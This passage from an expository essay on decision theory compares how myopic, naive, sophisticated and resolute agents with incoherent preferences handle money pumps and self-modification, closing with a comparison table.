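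In the standard money pump, suppose the agent expected only two offers, planned to become C and then B, and has done so. An unexpected third offer now lets it swap B for A⁻. Its plan doesn't include this offer, and if it compares only B and A⁻, it accepts. If it instead asks which ending it would have planned for had it known about all three offers, it rules out A⁻, because A was available at the start and covers A⁻. It therefore refuses and pays nothing.

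But the agent must remember that it once had A, and an agent that has run out of storage may not. Armstrong suggests that when an agent's record grows too long to consult, the agent might replace it with a utility function that fits its past choices. After Three Offers, the agent that remembers its choices would have recorded "A over B" and "C over A". The simplest ranking that fits is C, A, B, which is one of the three repairs that would have made the agent coherent. An agent can therefore end up with coherent preferences without ever wanting them, because they take up less space than a list of all its past choices.

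### Whether the old preferences still matter

A resolute agent can seem to have become coherent even if it hasn't modified itself. Each plan that Jaffray's shortcut generates is one that an expected-gain maximizer would choose, given the right probabilities, so someone who watches the agent follow such a plan through a single decision tree could think it is coherent.

The difference appears when the agent has no plan and so swaps A for C, or takes the 16 on Tuesday. No unchanging utility function over the designs or the payments fits both its planned and unplanned choices.

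So the agent has kept its incoherent preferences in an important sense, because they still determine which plans it finds acceptable and what it does when it has no plan. They would also guide its choices again if it lost its resolve. Someone who assumed the agent was coherent would make false predictions in all of these cases.

These differences become rarer as the agent's plans cover more. At the extreme, an agent makes one ultra choice that provides for everything that could ever happen to it, and after that its preferences have no effect on what it does. They might still exist as a ranking in its memory, but it would have no reason to rewrite or keep them. An agent whose plans cover less is still recognizably incoherent, and its preferences are more likely to cause it losses when it gets offers it didn't foresee.

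### The four models compared

The table assumes that each successor uses the same choice rule as its predecessor, and that the rewrite on Monday is free.

| Problem | Model | Where the agent ends | What it pays | What it rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Offers | Myopic | C | Nothing | Its design, from A to C |
| | Naive | B or C | Nothing | Its design, from A to B or C |
| | Sophisticated | A, locked (A⁻) | The fee | Its ability to modify itself, which it removes |
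| | Resolute | A, B or C, depending on its plan | Nothing | Nothing if it plans to keep A, otherwise its design |
| Two-Step Rewrite | Myopic | D2, worth 2 to D0 | No fee, but it gets 3 less than by staying D0 | Its design, twice |
| | Naive | D2, worth 2 to D0 | No fee, but it gets 3 less than by staying D0 | Its design, twice |
| | Sophisticated | D0, worth 5 | Nothing | Nothing |
| | Resolute | D1, worth 6, if D1 also inherits the plan; if D0 foresees that it won't, D0, worth 5 | Nothing | Its design, once, or nothing |
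| Tuesday or Wednesday | Myopic | 16 on Tuesday, unless it happens to make the rewrite | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| | Naive | 16 on Tuesday, unless it happens to make the rewrite | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| | Sophisticated | 30 on Wednesday | Nothing, though it would pay up to 2 on Monday | Its discounting |
| | Resolute | 30 on Wednesday | Nothing | Nothing |
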